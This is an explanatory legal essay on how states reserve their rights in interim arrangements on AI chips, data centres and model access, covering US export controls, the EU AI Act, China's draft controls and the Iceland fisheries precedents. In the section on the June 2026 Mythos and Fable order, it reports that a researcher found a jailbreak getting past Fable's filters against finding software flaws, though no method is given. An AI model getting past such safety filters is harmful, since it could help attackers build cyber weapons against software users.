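# Reservation-of-rights clauses in interim international arrangements on AI compute and model access

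## What it means to reserve rights in an interim arrangement

A reservation of rights is a statement that taking part in an arrangement does not give up or weaken a party's legal position. States write such statements into temporary agreements when they need working rules now but still disagree about who has the authority to make them. Suppose one state hosts a large data centre that uses chips made by companies in another state. The exporting state believes that its export laws still apply to the chips abroad. The host state believes that only its own law applies in its territory. They agree that inspectors from the exporting state may count the chips for one year. After the year ends and relations worsen, the exporting state's lawyers argue that the host accepted their government's authority over the chips by letting the inspectors in.

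A state makes a jurisdictional concession when it says or does something that another state can later use against it on a question of jurisdiction. Lawyers can argue that a state has made one through acquiescence (acceptance inferred from silence), estoppel (a bar on abandoning a clear position that another state has relied on to its detriment) or subsequent practice (conduct that shows how the parties read their treaty). States reserve their rights in order to block these arguments in advance.

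### Why states make interim arrangements

An interim arrangement is a temporary set of rules, binding or not, that applies while a larger question remains unsettled. One type that diplomats have long used is the *modus vivendi*, which the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines as a record of a temporary agreement that the parties intend to replace with something more permanent and detailed. It is usually informal and never requires ratification, the formal act by which a state confirms that a treaty binds it. States can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, gave urgency and the wish to build trust as typical reasons for doing so in a 2021 UN report. Both reasons also apply readily to AI chips and models, which companies keep shipping and releasing while governments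 negotiate.

The law of the sea has the best-developed reasoning on reserving rights in interim arrangements. When two coastal states cannot agree where their offshore zones meet, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges them to make every effort to reach "provisional arrangements of a practical nature". The arbitral tribunal in *Guyana/Suriname*, a 2007 award on a boundary dispute between those two countries, explained that these arrangements are meant to let economic development in the disputed waters continue, because boundary disputes take a long time to resolve. The tribunal expected the parties to be conciliatory and even make concessions, because any provisional arrangement would be temporary and without prejudice to the final boundary, so neither side would give up its claim by compromising.

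In 1989 the presidents of Guyana and Suriname agreed that their petroleum agencies should work out joint use of the disputed area. A memorandum followed in 1991, but it covered only one oil concession, and Suriname never sent a delegation to finish the talks. In June 2000 Suriname threatened a drilling rig working for a company with a Guyanese concession. The tribunal in Guyana v. Suriname held that Suriname had breached its duty to seek a provisional arrangement.

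The comparison with AI is limited because the duty to negotiate in that convention concerns maritime boundaries and does not apply to a dispute over a data centre. It also depends on whether an interim measure has permanent effects. The tribunal distinguished seismic surveys, which a state may generally carry out alone in disputed waters, from oil extraction, which changes the seabed permanently and therefore needs the other side's agreement. Counting chips seems closer to a survey, while handing over a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, seems closer to extraction. A clause can preserve the legal position of the state that handed over the weights, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

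### Three kinds of jurisdiction

"Authority over the chips" is too vague for drafting. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), an encyclopedia entry on state power beyond national borders, divides jurisdiction into three kinds.

Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules for persons, things or conduct. California exercises it when it regulates AI companies based on where their users are. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the state's legislation applies regardless of where a company is registered, and one statute covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users.

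Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority to decide competing claims, normally through courts. An author might sue at home over a model that a foreign company trained and hosts abroad. According to *Jurisdiction over Ubiquitous Copyright Infringements* (2026), a court must still find a territorial link before taking such a case, such as the residence of the parties, the location of property or the place where the acts in question occurred.

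Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel compliance. Officials exercise it when they enter a data centre over its operator's objection or seize its chips.

The division matters because international law is much stricter about enforcement than about making rules or deciding cases. The leading authority is still the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice considered whether a Turkish court could try a French national over a collision on the high seas. Kamminga concedes that the case is peculiar because it is old, it concerned a shipping accident, and the court's president decided it by a casting vote. Its rule on enforcement is nevertheless uncontroversial. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. For making rules and deciding cases, Kamminga's test is whether the state has a sufficient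 connection to the foreign event. The court spoke of a "wide measure of discretion", but Kamminga finds that state practice does not support so broad a freedom.

In the chip inspection example, the exporting state could not lawfully send inspectors without the host's permission, which the arrangement supplied. The host therefore has a reasonable answer to any claim that it recognised an existing right to inspect, since a state with such a right would not have needed permission. Its position is weaker on prescriptive jurisdiction. If the host helped the inspectors compare their chip count with the conditions in the exporting state's licences, the exporting state can argue that the host treated those conditions as valid rules for a building on the host's territory. A clause that reserved the host's position only on inspections would leave that argument open.

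### Several claims on the same chips

For most property, it is obvious which country's law applies, but several countries' laws could often apply to compute (the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models). The same is true of model access, which is the ability to use, test or inspect a model, either remotely or by holding its weights. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists possible grounds for deciding whose law an AI system ought to follow: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people affected by its actions are. Under export controls, the origin of the chips also matters.

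The state where the data centre stands has the most conventional claim, because territory is the ordinary basis of jurisdiction, but other states may also have claims. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for computing capacity. The 48% figure is approximate, partly because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. It does suggest that a government can build data centres at home while another government has legal power over the company that runs them.

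That hold rests on nationality, a well-established ground for a state to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. It applies to AI developers as well as data centre operators. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Order Forces Commercial Suspension of Two Frontier AI Models* reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered an AI developer to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models. Such an order can cut off a customer abroad without anyone entering a foreign data centre.

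The user's state argues that it can regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects inside its borders, although states disagree on how far this principle goes.

Chip origin is the most contestable of the four bases, and the exporting state in the example depends on it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, can restrict the cloud computing that a foreign data centre sells by attaching conditions to a chip export licence (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The potential reach is very wide, because AI infrastructure runs almost entirely on one chip maker's products, according to a University of Oxford study covered in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Yet the origin of goods is not among the five general principles of jurisdiction that Kamminga reviews, so an exporting state has to argue from national security, effects or the buyer's agreement to the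 licence terms. Other governments have resisted comparable claims. In 1982 the United States tried to stop non-US firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, but it eventually suspended enforcement after diplomatic protests and the blocking statutes that affected states adopted as countermeasures.

All of these states can be right at once, at least about prescriptive jurisdiction. Kamminga warns that the principles overlap, that a claim that fits one of them is not automatically lawful, and that governments pick whichever suits their policy. A good claim also does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government's ability to compel access to data or restrict the use of compute depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. This is a large part of why governments bargain. The exporting state may have a rule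 but no inspectors in the host state, while the host controls the territory but wants the next shipment of chips.

### Reservation of rights, treaty reservation, declaration and withdrawal

A reservation of rights is different from a reservation to a treaty. Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty reservation as a unilateral statement that a state makes when it signs, ratifies or otherwise joins a treaty, and that "purports to exclude or to modify" the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. A reservation of rights does not change a party's duties, but limits what others may infer from the party's performance of them.

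Suppose the chip-counting rules formed part of a treaty among ten states. If the host joined on the condition that inspectors may not enter military data centres, it would be making a treaty reservation. It would owe less than the text requires, and under article 21 each state that accepted the reservation would owe the host correspondingly less. If the host instead allowed every inspection, including those of military data centres, but declared that the visits proved nothing about the exporting state's authority, it would be reserving its rights.

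| | Treaty reservation | Reservation of rights |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The state's duties under the treaty | The inferences others may draw from taking part |
| Who makes it | One state (or several jointly), by unilateral statement | One state alone, or all parties in an agreed clause |
| When | On signing or joining, with narrow exceptions | In the text, on joining or during performance |
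| Where it can appear | Only in relation to a treaty, and in the strict sense not a bilateral one | Any arrangement, binding or not |

The last row matters because many arrangements on compute are likely to have two parties. In 2011 the International Law Commission adopted a *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*. Under its guideline 1.6.1, a state that attaches a "reservation" to a signed bilateral treaty in order to change its provisions is asking the other side to renegotiate, not making a reservation. The Guide also excludes from its scope statements that joining a treaty does not imply recognition of an entity. Reservations of rights appear in the same official lists as treaty reservations, which adds to the confusion. For example, the United Nations Treaty Collection page for the Vienna Convention includes a statement from Argentina that applying the convention to disputed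 territories does not imply that any claimant has abandoned its position, though this statement changes no duty under the convention.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes treaty reservation provisions as covering any possibility of modifying a treaty after it enters into force, which is closer to amendment. Under the Guide, a state may not make a reservation after it has agreed to be bound unless the treaty allows it or no other party opposes it. A negotiator who relied on Finke's description could ask for the wrong clause.

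An interpretative declaration is a unilateral statement about what a treaty or one of its provisions means. The host might declare that "chip" covers processors installed in servers but not spares in a warehouse. If the other party to a bilateral treaty accepts the declaration, it becomes an authoritative reading of the text. States have often blurred the line between declarations and treaty reservations, sometimes on purpose. *Declarations, Statements and 'Disguised Reservations'* (2001) cites a 1998 count by the UN Secretary-General, in which at least 14 of 46 declarations that states had made on joining the Law of the Sea Convention appeared to go beyond what it permits. Denmark remarked that governments sometimes chose the label because a declaration looked "nicer" than a reservation. The legal effect that the state is trying to produce determines which one a statement is, whatever its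 label. A declaration can also reserve rights, for example where the host declares that it reads the inspection article as implying nothing about jurisdiction, but that reading remains only the host's view unless the other party accepts it.

A right to withdraw, by contrast, concerns the future. Leaving ends the host's duty to admit inspectors, but the exporting state can still cite the months in which the host admitted them. Withdrawal can also take longer than drafters assume. Under article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty imply a right to do so, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. A treaty meant to last one year would expire by the time the withdrawal took effect. Finke proposes four months' notice for an agreement limiting AI training, reasoning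 that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A state may well want both a reservation of rights and a right to withdraw, since neither can replace the other.

States usually reserve their rights through two kinds of clause. A non-prejudice clause provides that the arrangement, and acts done under it, do not affect the parties' legal positions. The Law of the Sea Convention has one, which BIICL's *Report on the Obligations of States under Articles 74(3) and 83(3)* quotes in full: "Such arrangements shall be without prejudice to the final delimitation." A non-recognition clause provides that dealing with another party does not accept its claimed status or authority. In the chip-counting example, a non-recognition clause would let the host receive the inspectors, stamp their papers and answer their questions without accepting that their government had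 any right to send them.

No tribunal is known to have ruled on either kind of clause in an arrangement about AI. Evidence on how these clauses perform comes mostly from fisheries, territorial disputes and arms control, where the contested object tends to stay in one place and there are usually fewer claimants. The practical question is what a state must write, and how it must then behave, to accept temporary rules on compute or model access without conceding the authority it disputes.

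## Listing the claims of authority over chips, data centres and model access

A clause can protect only a position that someone can later identify. If the host in the chip-counting example writes only that it keeps "all its rights", the exporting state can argue years later that the host never had a view on whether its data centres needed foreign licences, and so had nothing to preserve. Drafting should start with a list of what each party claims and what the claim attaches to, which may be a chip, a data centre, a model or the use of a model. The list should include objections, because rejecting another state's claim is also a legal position. Each entry needs a date, since the US claims alone changed several times in 2026.

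### US claims over chips abroad

The United States makes the widest claims over chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An item that is "subject to the EAR" stays under these rules wherever it goes. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the rules cover goods of US origin, anything exported from the United States, and foreign-made goods with enough US content, generally 25%.

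The remaining route is the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of specified US technology or production equipment. The rule matters a great deal for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. If a Taiwanese factory uses American machines to make an AI chip for a buyer in the host state, the seller may need a US licence to ship it, and the buyer may need one to send it on to another country, even if the chip never enters the United States. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies worldwide. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip under that version remains subject to the EAR after being built into a foreign-made server.

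A host state can object that a chip's origin is not an accepted basis of jurisdiction. The American reply that buyers agreed to the licence terms is weaker against a government than against a company, because a buyer's agreement does not bind the state where its data centre is located.

The United States has also claimed authority over models because of the chips used to train them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some closed models on the control list. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the control started at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations and came with its own foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, a model trained by a foreign company in a foreign data centre could need a US export licence if the data centre ran on controlled chips. The bureau announced in May 2025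 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A host should still list the claim, because the Trump administration's stated reason for dropping the rule, that it stifled innovation, was a policy judgment that left the question of authority open.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent time on one in a third country. The bureau restricted this practice through an interim final rule, which binds at once while the public comments on it. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

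Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", the bureau's measure of combined computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

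For a host state, the important change is that a new use of chips already in place can require a US licence. If an operator installs 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents half of them to a Chinese developer, the bureau treats the new use as an "in-country transfer" and the operator needs a licence, even though no chip has moved or changed owner. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this duty falls on anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Data centres that were already selling such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

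The rule also pushes foreign data centre operators to collect information about their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers belong to the restricted group. If the data centre cannot or will not answer adequately, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

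Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and the supplier files monthly reports. When the bureau reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country coordinates with it on enforcement. The Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, has also said that it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. These governments therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, but a US lawyer could later cite their cooperation as acceptance of US authority.

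American lawyers have mostly asked whether the bureau has the power to do this under US law. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had advised that selling computing capacity was outside the EAR, and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its powers to remote access. The department can answer that it is regulating the use of chips that were always subject to the EAR, and that any effect on the rental business follows from that. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presents the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions. This argument is reasonable for new shipments, but harder to make for a chip that entered the host state lawfully years ago with no such condition attached.

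Congress may soon strengthen the department's position. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on advanced chip exports. By early December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package. A statute would answer the objection that the bureau has exceeded its powers under US law, but not the one a foreign government is most likely to raise, which is that international law gives the United States no authority over how a local company uses its own computers. A host should therefore record the international law objection separately and not rely on the one based on US law.

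### The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department made its broadest claim over model access in a letter to a single company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos was especially good at finding flaws in software, and Fable had safety filters meant to block that use. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around those filters, and Amazon's chief executive passed the information to the government.

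*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the seriousness of the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, said it could make a working cyber weapon available and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed a handful of minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

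On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model, send it from one foreign country to another or transfer it within a foreign country. Anthropic also needed a licence to release either model to any foreign national inside the United States, including its own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

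Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. It had never sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

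The letter rested on two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that accompanies this power, in Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.
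- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows the bureau to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave this fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country. The department could reply that a customer in a friendly country might pass access on.

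The department eased the order on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees, but the restrictions on Fable stayed in place. The second letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day with additional filters.

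Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The department did not concede that it had lacked authority, so it can claim the same authority over the next model, and a foreign government should list the claim as live.

The European Commission responded that the US export controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Taken alone, that objection is to how the United States used its power and could imply that the power exists, so a government that disputes the power itself needs to say so.

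### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto queries a model hosted in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer crosses the border. The June letter treated this as an export of the model, although the bureau had taken a different view of comparable services for 17 years.

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. It added that providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality, but still needed a licence if they knew that their service would directly assist certain missile or weapons programmes. A 2011 opinion dealt with cloud providers' foreign IT staff, and DeButts (2014) summarises it along with the others. The last of them, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*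 (2014), concerned customers who used software on a US server without downloading it. The bureau found no export of the software, but noted that there might be an export of technology.

That qualification gives the department some room to reach a different conclusion. So does the bureau's standard caution, in the 2009 opinion, that different facts could lead to different obligations. Nobody in 2009 was asking about a model that could write working attack code. But the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and the industry had relied on them widely.

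The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the US House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would add "remote access" to the export control statute as a new category, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The inference is fair but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about what the law already covers, and only one chamber has passed this one.

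Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export under the regulations only if there is a "release". The bureau said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, and a Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The department would probably point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving such a program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

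Rozenshtein suggests more narrowly that particular answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This seems the most defensible version of the claim. It would support filters on certain answers much better than it would support a ban on all foreign use, and the June letter named the models themselves.

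These distinctions affect the wording of an interim arrangement. If a foreign safety agency agrees to test a US model remotely, and the text describes each test as an "export" or "release", the agency's government has adopted the disputed theory in the description itself, before the reservation clause. The term "remote test" would describe the same activity without adopting that theory.

### The European Union's claim over foreign providers

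The EU bases its claim on its market. Under article 2, the EU's 2024 AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI systems is used inside it. Some of the duties concern conduct outside the EU. Under recital 106, for example, providers should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law regardless of where they trained the model.

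Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can request documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate a model itself and request access to it through an API or to its source code. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

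A provider's home state can object that the EU is regulating how a foreign company builds models abroad, with fines calculated on sales outside Europe. The EU replies that the duties apply only to companies that choose to sell or supply there. This is a good defence of its prescriptive jurisdiction, but it does less to justify demanding source code on a server in the United States. The AI Office has no power to enter premises there and depends on the company's cooperation or its fear of a fine.

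The US and EU claims can conflict. If the June order had still been in force in August, Anthropic would have needed a US licence before letting AI Office staff in Brussels query Fable, while EU law allowed the office to demand that access. A one-year arrangement between the US and the EU could settle who may test what, but each would have to avoid implying that the other's permission was legally necessary.

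### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

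China's draft therefore stops short of what the United States claimed in June. It would not cover a foreign agency that tests a Chinese model over the internet, but a foreign company that wants to run a restricted model on its own servers would depend on a Chinese exporter's compliance. The claim is conventional as a control on technology leaving China. A host state would have more reason to object if China tried to use an export approval to control what happened to the model afterwards. China could reply, as the United States does about chips, that the recipient had accepted the conditions. A government should be careful to treat this argument the same way for American chips and Chinese models.

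### The host state's claim

A state can license and inspect the data centres on its territory and require their operators to report, without anyone else's agreement. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI.

Few states would deny this authority, but states disagree about whether it is exclusive. An exporting state can argue that an operator may owe duties under two legal systems at once, and that a chip's location does not cancel the conditions attached to it. It can also refuse to supply more chips. The host can reply that a threat to withhold goods is bargaining power, not evidence of legal authority. The host can also accept that a local operator promised its supplier to follow US conditions, while denying that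 US regulations bind the operator directly. If the host leaves that distinction off the list, other states can interpret the operator's compliance either as keeping a contract or as obeying US law.

The exporting state also takes a risk if its inspectors apply for local permits and follow local reporting rules. The host can then say that the exporting state accepted the host's authority to decide whether and how anyone checks the chips.

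The table lists the claims. Where no government is known to have protested, the third column gives the party with the most reason to do so.

| Claim | Legal basis | Who disputes it, or could | Act that could look like acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: advanced chips stay under US export law abroad | EAR, including the foreign direct product rule | Host states, because origin is not an accepted basis of jurisdiction | The host checks chips against the conditions in US licences |
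| United States: foreign data centres need a licence to sell large amounts of computing power to restricted companies | EAR section 744.24, in force since 19 November 2026 | US lawyers question the statutory power; host states could object to US control of local use | The host orders operators to obtain US licences or give customer records to US officials |
| United States: foreign use of a US-hosted model is an export | Section 4817(b)(1) and EAR section 744.22(b), as used in the June letter, since withdrawn | A customer that sued, and legal scholars; foreign users' governments could | A foreign agency applies for a US licence before testing a model remotely |
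| European Union: foreign providers must follow the AI Act and submit to evaluation | Placing a model on the EU market; AI Act, article 2 and the AI Office's powers | Foreign providers and their home states | The home state helps the AI Office to inspect source code and cites the AI Act as the reason |
| China: deploying listed AI technology overseas needs approval | Draft export controls of October 2026 | States that host Chinese models, if the controls continue after delivery | The host asks China to approve a change to a model already running on local servers |
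| Host state: its law governs data centres in its territory | Territorial jurisdiction | Exporting states, if the host claims that only its law applies | Foreign inspectors apply for the host's permits and follow its reporting rules |

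## How tribunals decide whether an interim rule concedes authority

Any act in the last column of that table could look like acceptance of another state's authority. Whether a tribunal would treat it as acceptance depends on which argument the other state makes. A reservation of rights helps against some arguments much more than against others.

### Four routes to a concession

An interim rule concedes authority most directly through its text. Under article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a tribunal gives a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If the chip-counting arrangement refers to "chips under the exporting state's jurisdiction", the exporting state doesn't need to rely on later conduct, because the host has signed a text that accepts that jurisdiction. The tribunal must read the phrase together with any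 non-prejudice clause, since both are part of the same text. The host would argue that the clause makes the phrase only a label for the chips, and the exporting state would answer that the parties wouldn't have chosen such specific wording unless they meant it.

Subsequent practice matters most when the two states already have an older treaty. If they once agreed to control strategic goods "within their jurisdiction", the exporting state could cite a year of inspections as evidence that both governments understand those words to cover chips abroad. The test is whether the conduct shows a common understanding of what the treaty means. A non-prejudice clause is good evidence that there is no such understanding, because the parties agreed in writing to leave the question open.

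To decide whether a state has acquiesced, tribunals consider whether it stayed silent when the circumstances called for a reaction. A reservation-of-rights clause works as an objection made in advance, so the host state need not protest at every inspectors' visit. But the clause covers only what the arrangement covers. If the inspectors start ordering the operator to disconnect customers, which the arrangement does not provide for, the host should object at once.

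Estoppel requires the exporting state to show that it relied to its detriment on a clear position taken by the host, so silence is not enough. For example, the host's trade minister might write that the government accepts the licence conditions, and the exporting state might then approve 20,000 more chips. If the host later denied that the conditions ever applied, the exporting state could argue that it gave up control of those chips because of the letter. A reservation-of-rights clause makes it hard to claim reliance on routine cooperation, because both sides knew that cooperating did not concede authority. The clause gives much less protection against a claim based on a separate, specific assurance like the minister's.

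### Britain, Iceland and the notes of 1961

The best evidence of how a non-prejudice clause works in practice is the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case* (1974), a dispute between the United Kingdom and Iceland decided by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The two countries had made two agreements about the same fishing grounds, twelve years apart, and the Court treated them very differently.

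Iceland's economy depended on fishing, and its government wanted to keep foreign trawlers further from its coast. In 1958 it claimed an exclusive fishing zone of 12 nautical miles. The United Kingdom rejected the claim and British trawlers kept fishing inside it, which led to incidents. The two governments settled the matter in March 1961 by exchanging diplomatic notes. In its note, Iceland said it would keep working to extend its limits, promised six months' notice of any extension, and agreed that either side could take a resulting dispute to the International Court of Justice.

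In 1972 Iceland extended its limit to 50 miles and the United Kingdom sued. Iceland refused to take part, arguing that the 1961 notes had terminated and the Court had no jurisdiction. That August the Court ordered Iceland not to enforce the new limit against British vessels while the case continued, and capped the British catch at 170,000 tons a year. Iceland enforced the limit anyway. As incidents became more frequent, the two prime ministers held talks, and on 13 November 1973 their governments concluded an interim agreement.

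| | 1961 notes | 1973 interim agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties called it | A settlement of the dispute | An interim agreement, pending a settlement |
| Main rule | The UK stops objecting to a 12-mile zone | British vessels may fish in the disputed area, on terms that assume a catch of about 130,000 tonnes a year |
| Duration | No end stated for the 12-mile zone; three years for British fishing in parts of it | Two years |
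| Reservation of rights | The UK reserves its rights towards third parties | The agreement does not affect either government's legal position or rights, and nor does its termination |
| Effect in 1974 | The 12-mile zone was no longer in dispute | The UK could continue its case against the 50-mile zone |

The United Kingdom had also reserved its rights in 1961, but only towards third parties, so another coastal state could not easily cite the notes as proof that Britain accepted 12-mile zones in general. The reservation did not protect the United Kingdom against Iceland, because it had promised Iceland that it would no longer object.

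In 1974, the International Court of Justice treated the question of the 12-mile zone as closed, relying on the notes and on the United Kingdom's application of the same limit to its own coastal waters since 1964. A government that disputes another's claim should therefore check its own laws as well as its treaties. A host that denies that export conditions can continue to apply to a chip abroad weakens its position if it attaches similar conditions to its own exports.

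The British reply in the 1961 notes also said that the United Kingdom accepted the terms in view of Iceland's "exceptional dependence" on coastal fisheries. Thirteen years later the Court cited this polite phrase as explicit recognition of that dependence when it considered whether Iceland had preferential fishing rights beyond the 12-mile line. The phrase was not decisive, because by then the United Kingdom had openly accepted that Iceland had some preferential rights. Still, negotiators often write sentences like this to make a compromise easier for the other side. If a host state's preamble recognises the exporting state's "vital security interest" in the chips, the exporting state could later cite those words to support a claim of jurisdiction based on national security.

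### Why the 1973 agreement barred no claim

Britain's case against Iceland was still pending when the two governments made the 1973 agreement, so the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the agreement had ended the case. Iceland was absent and had not made that argument, but the Court examined the point anyway and found that the agreement did not bar or limit Britain's claim.

The Court relied mainly on the agreement's wording. The parties had described the agreement as interim, limited it to fishing in the disputed area, made it "pending a settlement of the substantive dispute", and declared it to be without prejudice to either government's legal position or rights. Nothing in the text waived a claim or mentioned the court case. The Court concluded from these "saving clauses" that the dispute continued and that both sides kept their rights, claims and positions. It contrasted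 the agreement with the 1961 notes, which the parties had called a settlement.

The Court also distinguished the agreement from a "phasing-out" agreement, in which both sides consent to one side's fishing rights gradually ending over a set number of years. This distinction could matter a great deal for compute. A host that agrees its data centres will rent out no more than a fixed amount of unlicensed computing power for one year has accepted a temporary cap. But if it agrees to reduce that amount every quarter until it reaches zero, the exporting state can argue that the host consented to end the practice, and a general non-prejudice clause would be hard to reconcile with the schedule.

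The Court then looked at what each government had said about the agreement. On the day it was concluded, the British prime minister told the House of Commons that the country's position before the Court remained "exactly as it is". The Court took this as confirming how the United Kingdom understood the text. In a letter of January 1974, Iceland instead presented the agreement as a way to help British trawlers adjust to its own fisheries law, which implied that the law already applied to them. The Court quoted the letter without suggesting that it changed the agreement's effect. The text contained neither government's legal theory, so each could describe the agreement to suit its own.

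The Court also reasoned that if an interim agreement prevented it from giving judgment, states would hesitate to make such agreements in future, even ones that would reduce friction and avoid risks to peace. It considered this contrary to the UN Charter's purpose of settling disputes peacefully. This policy argument is useful to any state that has cooperated under a temporary arrangement, because it gives a tribunal a reason to protect cooperation in general, whatever the merits of the particular claim. However, the text of the agreement already supported the same conclusion, and the Court did not suggest that the policy argument would protect a state that had agreed to give up its position.

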